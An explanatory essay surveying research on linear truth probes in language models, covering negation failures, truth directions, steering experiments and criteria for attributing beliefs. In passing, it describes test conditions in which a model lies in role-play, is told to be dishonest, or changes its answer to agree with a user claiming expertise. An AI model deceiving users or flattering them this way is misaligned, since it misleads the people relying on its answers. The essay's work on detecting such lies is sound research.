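In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe with hidden layers on activations for statements labelled true or false, such as "Penguins can fly", and reported high accuracy. Their data contained no negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein tested these probes in earlier work that they recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

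Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had proposed a method that needs no labels. It turns each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", so that exactly one is true. After removing the average difference between "yes" and "no" statements, it trains a probe to give each statement a probability p of being true. The probe minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

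L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Any property that exactly one statement in each pair has can minimise this loss, whether that property is being true or being what most Westerners believe. Reversing every answer of a perfectly consistent probe also leaves the loss at zero, so the loss can't show which end of the scale means "true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the method may find whichever suitable property is most prominent in the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the method, too, was unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

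### A truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a linear code for truth in the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. They first swapped activations between prompts about Toronto and Chicago and found that the activations at the end of a statement affected whether the model labelled it true or false. Those activations formed visibly separate groups for true and false statements.

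In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements that one number was larger than another separated in the opposite direction to true and false statements that one was smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated in a common direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the published probes with decoders given only the wording of the statements. The wording decoders were close to useless on most datasets, and the probes generally transferred much better between datasets. But when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording decoder got every statement wrong, and the probes were right only 7 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 55 per cent in the larger one.

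A probe might also detect how likely a text is instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark had reason to check this, because the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to affirmative translation statements correlated strongly with their truth (r = 0.95). For negated ones the correlation was −0.89, because the likely ending of a negated statement can make it false, as "France" does after "Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements, so the models must encode something relevant to truth beyond likelihood.

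Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the states for false translation statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label them. An effect of 0 means that the labels did not change, and 1 means that the model treated the altered statements like genuine statements of the opposite kind. These are results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Direction | False to true | True to false |
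|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with negations | logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic probe | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The two city-trained directions classified the test statements about equally well but had very different effects. This makes sense because a difference of averages points from one group of activations to the other, whereas a logistic probe's weights are fitted to classify them. The third row is more troubling because a direction for likely text changed the answers almost as much as a truth direction in one of the two tests. The test statements were the affirmative translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, so repeating the intervention on negated translations would show which of the two explains the effect.

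### Why "not" reverses a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with a second direction. They approximated each statement's activation vector as

a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, does so only when the statement is affirmative, and a "not" turns it round.

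Suppose a probe uses the difference between the averages for true and false affirmative statements. Its weights then point along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, its average score for true ones exceeds its average for false ones by

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If the two directions are equally long, the probe can't separate true from false negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

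In Llama 3 8B, t_G alone separated true from false statements well, whether they were affirmative or negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.) A classifier built on t_G was 94 per cent accurate on topics left out of training. It was equally accurate on lies and honest answers that the model gave in role-play, such as when playing an estate agent hiding termites, while logistic regression was 79 per cent accurate on these answers. Bürger and colleagues did not test whether changing these directions affected the model's output.

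The second direction, t_P, tracks the product τp, which is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". It therefore gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same value, and may record only that Paris and France belong together. To compute truth from this, the model must also account for the "not", which requires a non-linear step, as with the colours of Othello discs.

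*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a progression across layers that fits this explanation. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 0.1. Each accounted for about a third at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, and t_G dominated by the middle layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, but probes trained on later layers transferred well. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe the model partway through computing whether a statement is true.

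### How far the directions transfer

The layer at which truth can be decoded also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues could decode the truth of simple facts in early layers, but the truth of arithmetic equations, or of claims about how many of five cities were in Germany, only in much later ones. Probes transferred worse as the number of steps grew. Telling the model to assess correctness changed the truth directions and could improve transfer among factual tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had suggested that success on negation depends more on the model than on the probe, but it used a lenient criterion, counting any AUROC above 0.5 (chance) as success.

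*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others. But they mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, in two further cases. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because these violated the instruction.

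A perfect detector of factual truth should score near 0 in the second case, because the labels are reversed, so failure there is not straightforward evidence against a truth direction. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, but the reversed labels meant it had to score a true statement as honest in one setting and as a lie in another. It must therefore be tracking something closer to whether the model is doing what the user expects, so its success does not establish a general direction for factual truth.

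Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe transfers to a new task almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more. Ordinary cosine similarity gave an R² of 0.56. The weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the result shows little more than that a probe transfers when it agrees with one trained on the new task. The weighted version does have the advantage that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of inner product.

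They also steered Llama-3.1-8B while it chose between right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log odds of the right answer by 0.05 on average, multiplying the odds by about 1.05. A general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the direction that best detects truth across settings need not be one the model uses to answer questions.

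*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a full linear probe's advantage over a single truth axis grows with the share of facts that a model cannot produce. A high probe score on those facts is weak evidence that the model represents them as true.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a model trained on text would separate true from false. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, the accuracy of a passage so far helps predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error. But the model could be using the reliability of a passage as much as the truth of each sentence.

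### What the probe reads and what drives the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to examine the general truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

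| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading more than the features high in both rankings did, but they flipped half as many answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. The study's title is therefore too strong. Its result is that a probe's weights alone don't identify the features responsible, because a feature can align closely with the probe but contribute little if it is seldom active. The first set in the table took activity into account and flipped nearly as many answers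 as removing the whole direction did.

Tiwari and colleagues also point out that in one test 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, which they take as a sign of causal control. But the model had answered "True" 710 times out of 800, so the contrast in rates is much smaller, with 12 per cent of "True" answers changing and 4 per cent of "False" ones.

A more serious problem is that every prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The instructed answer was therefore "False" whenever the statement was true, and a probe at the last position before the answer could be decoding either the statement's truth or the instructed answer. Because the experiment covered only one layer of one model, it can't show which.

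### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, each to a degree, before researchers treat it as a belief.

*Accuracy* requires that the decoded values be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise, beliefs would not help explain why the model succeeds. *Coherence* requires that the values fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. *Uniformity* requires that one decoding method work across subjects, so a direction that marked truth in geography but falsehood in arithmetic would fail. They call this a practical requirement, because a model could track truth piecemeal in ways researchers couldn't easily read. *Use* requires that the model use the state to determine what it writes.

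Accuracy asks only for decodability, since researchers can check it one statement at a time. Coherence asks for something like resemblance. Let b(s) be 1 if the decoder reads statement s as true and 0 otherwise. Coherence then requires that

b(not s) = 1 − b(s) and b(s and t) = min{b(s), b(t)}.

Logical relations among statements must correspond to arithmetic relations among the decoded values, which makes b a homomorphism. (For degrees of belief, the values have to follow the rules of probability instead.)

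An accurate decoder isn't necessarily coherent. If it is right about 80 per cent of a set of statements and 80 per cent of their negations, it might contradict itself on as many as 40 per cent of the pairs, or on none. A coherent decoder can also be inaccurate. Ten logically independent statements have 1,024 coherent assignments of truth values, and only one is correct. Others might match what is true in a novel or what a conspiracy theory claims. Coherence alone doesn't determine which assignment is correct, and the ring of weekdays had the same weakness.

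Burns and colleagues train a probe to be coherent on negations, so its coherence on similar pairs is weak evidence about the model. Bürger and colleagues provide better evidence. They learned a general direction from simple affirmative and negated statements, and it also separated true from false compound statements formed with "and" or "or". But the model might compute the truth of each compound statement without using stored truth values for its parts.

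Showing that a model uses a representation is also harder for belief than for grammar, where Harding applied a similar criterion. If a researcher changes a noun from plural to singular, the verb should change too. But the effect of a belief depends on what the system is trying to do, and a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing the model's advice. If a model recommends an umbrella for the rain, shifting its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" should make that advice worse.

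### From a feature to a proposition

Even a perfect truth direction would only mark something as true. Someone who says that a model believes Paris is in France also needs to show what is being marked. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the concepts, propositions and attitudes that such a claim involves. *Paris* is a concept. That Paris is in France is a proposition, which can be true or false. Believing a proposition, wanting it to be true and supposing it for the sake of argument are different attitudes towards it. A system that expects an earthquake and one that aims to cause an earthquake may represent the same proposition but have different attitudes towards it.

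A sparse autoencoder can show that features for Paris and France are active, but the same two features would presumably be active for both "Paris is in France" and "France is in Paris". Chalmers thinks there can't be a separate feature for every proposition, so researchers need to find out how a model combines concepts. He cites Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which names and countries belong together. By combining the probes, they could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for kinds of proposition chosen in advance.

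Attitudes are even harder to detect. A truth probe's training labels mark each statement as true or false, so the probe can't distinguish a model that believes a statement from one that merely recognises that the user does. It's also unclear how to extend probes to goals, since nobody has an independent list of a model's goals to use as labels. Chalmers proposes a broad notion of attitude that covers even a thermostat, which represents a temperature and has a target in some minimal sense. He therefore doesn't think researchers must first decide whether models have minds.

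Many theories of mental content rely on the information a state carries, its later use, or both. Experiments that edit a model's stored facts rely almost entirely on use. Researchers edited one model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. The edit passed this test of use, but it failed a test of coherence because the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called".

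### What would count for and against the claim

If decodability is enough, the best remaining test is to separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Researchers could train a probe on plain facts, then test it on popular misconceptions that the model reliably corrects when asked. If the probe classified the misconceptions as false, that would support the claim that the model represents truth, whereas classifying them as true would show that the probe detects common belief.

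Someone who requires resemblance should test whether the model uses the logical relations between statements. In a sentence joining two statements with "and", the researcher could change the model's internal state for the first statement from true to false. The decoded value for the whole sentence should then change if the second statement is true and stay the same if it is false. If the value changed equally in both cases, the model would not be combining the statements as "and" requires, even if a probe could accurately decode the truth value of each one.

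To show that the model uses a direction to represent truth, an intervention on it has to affect more than a labelling task. Moving the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the truth direction should change both whether the model calls the statement true and what it tells someone to take out in the rain. If only the label changed, the direction would be better described as representing the model's next answer.
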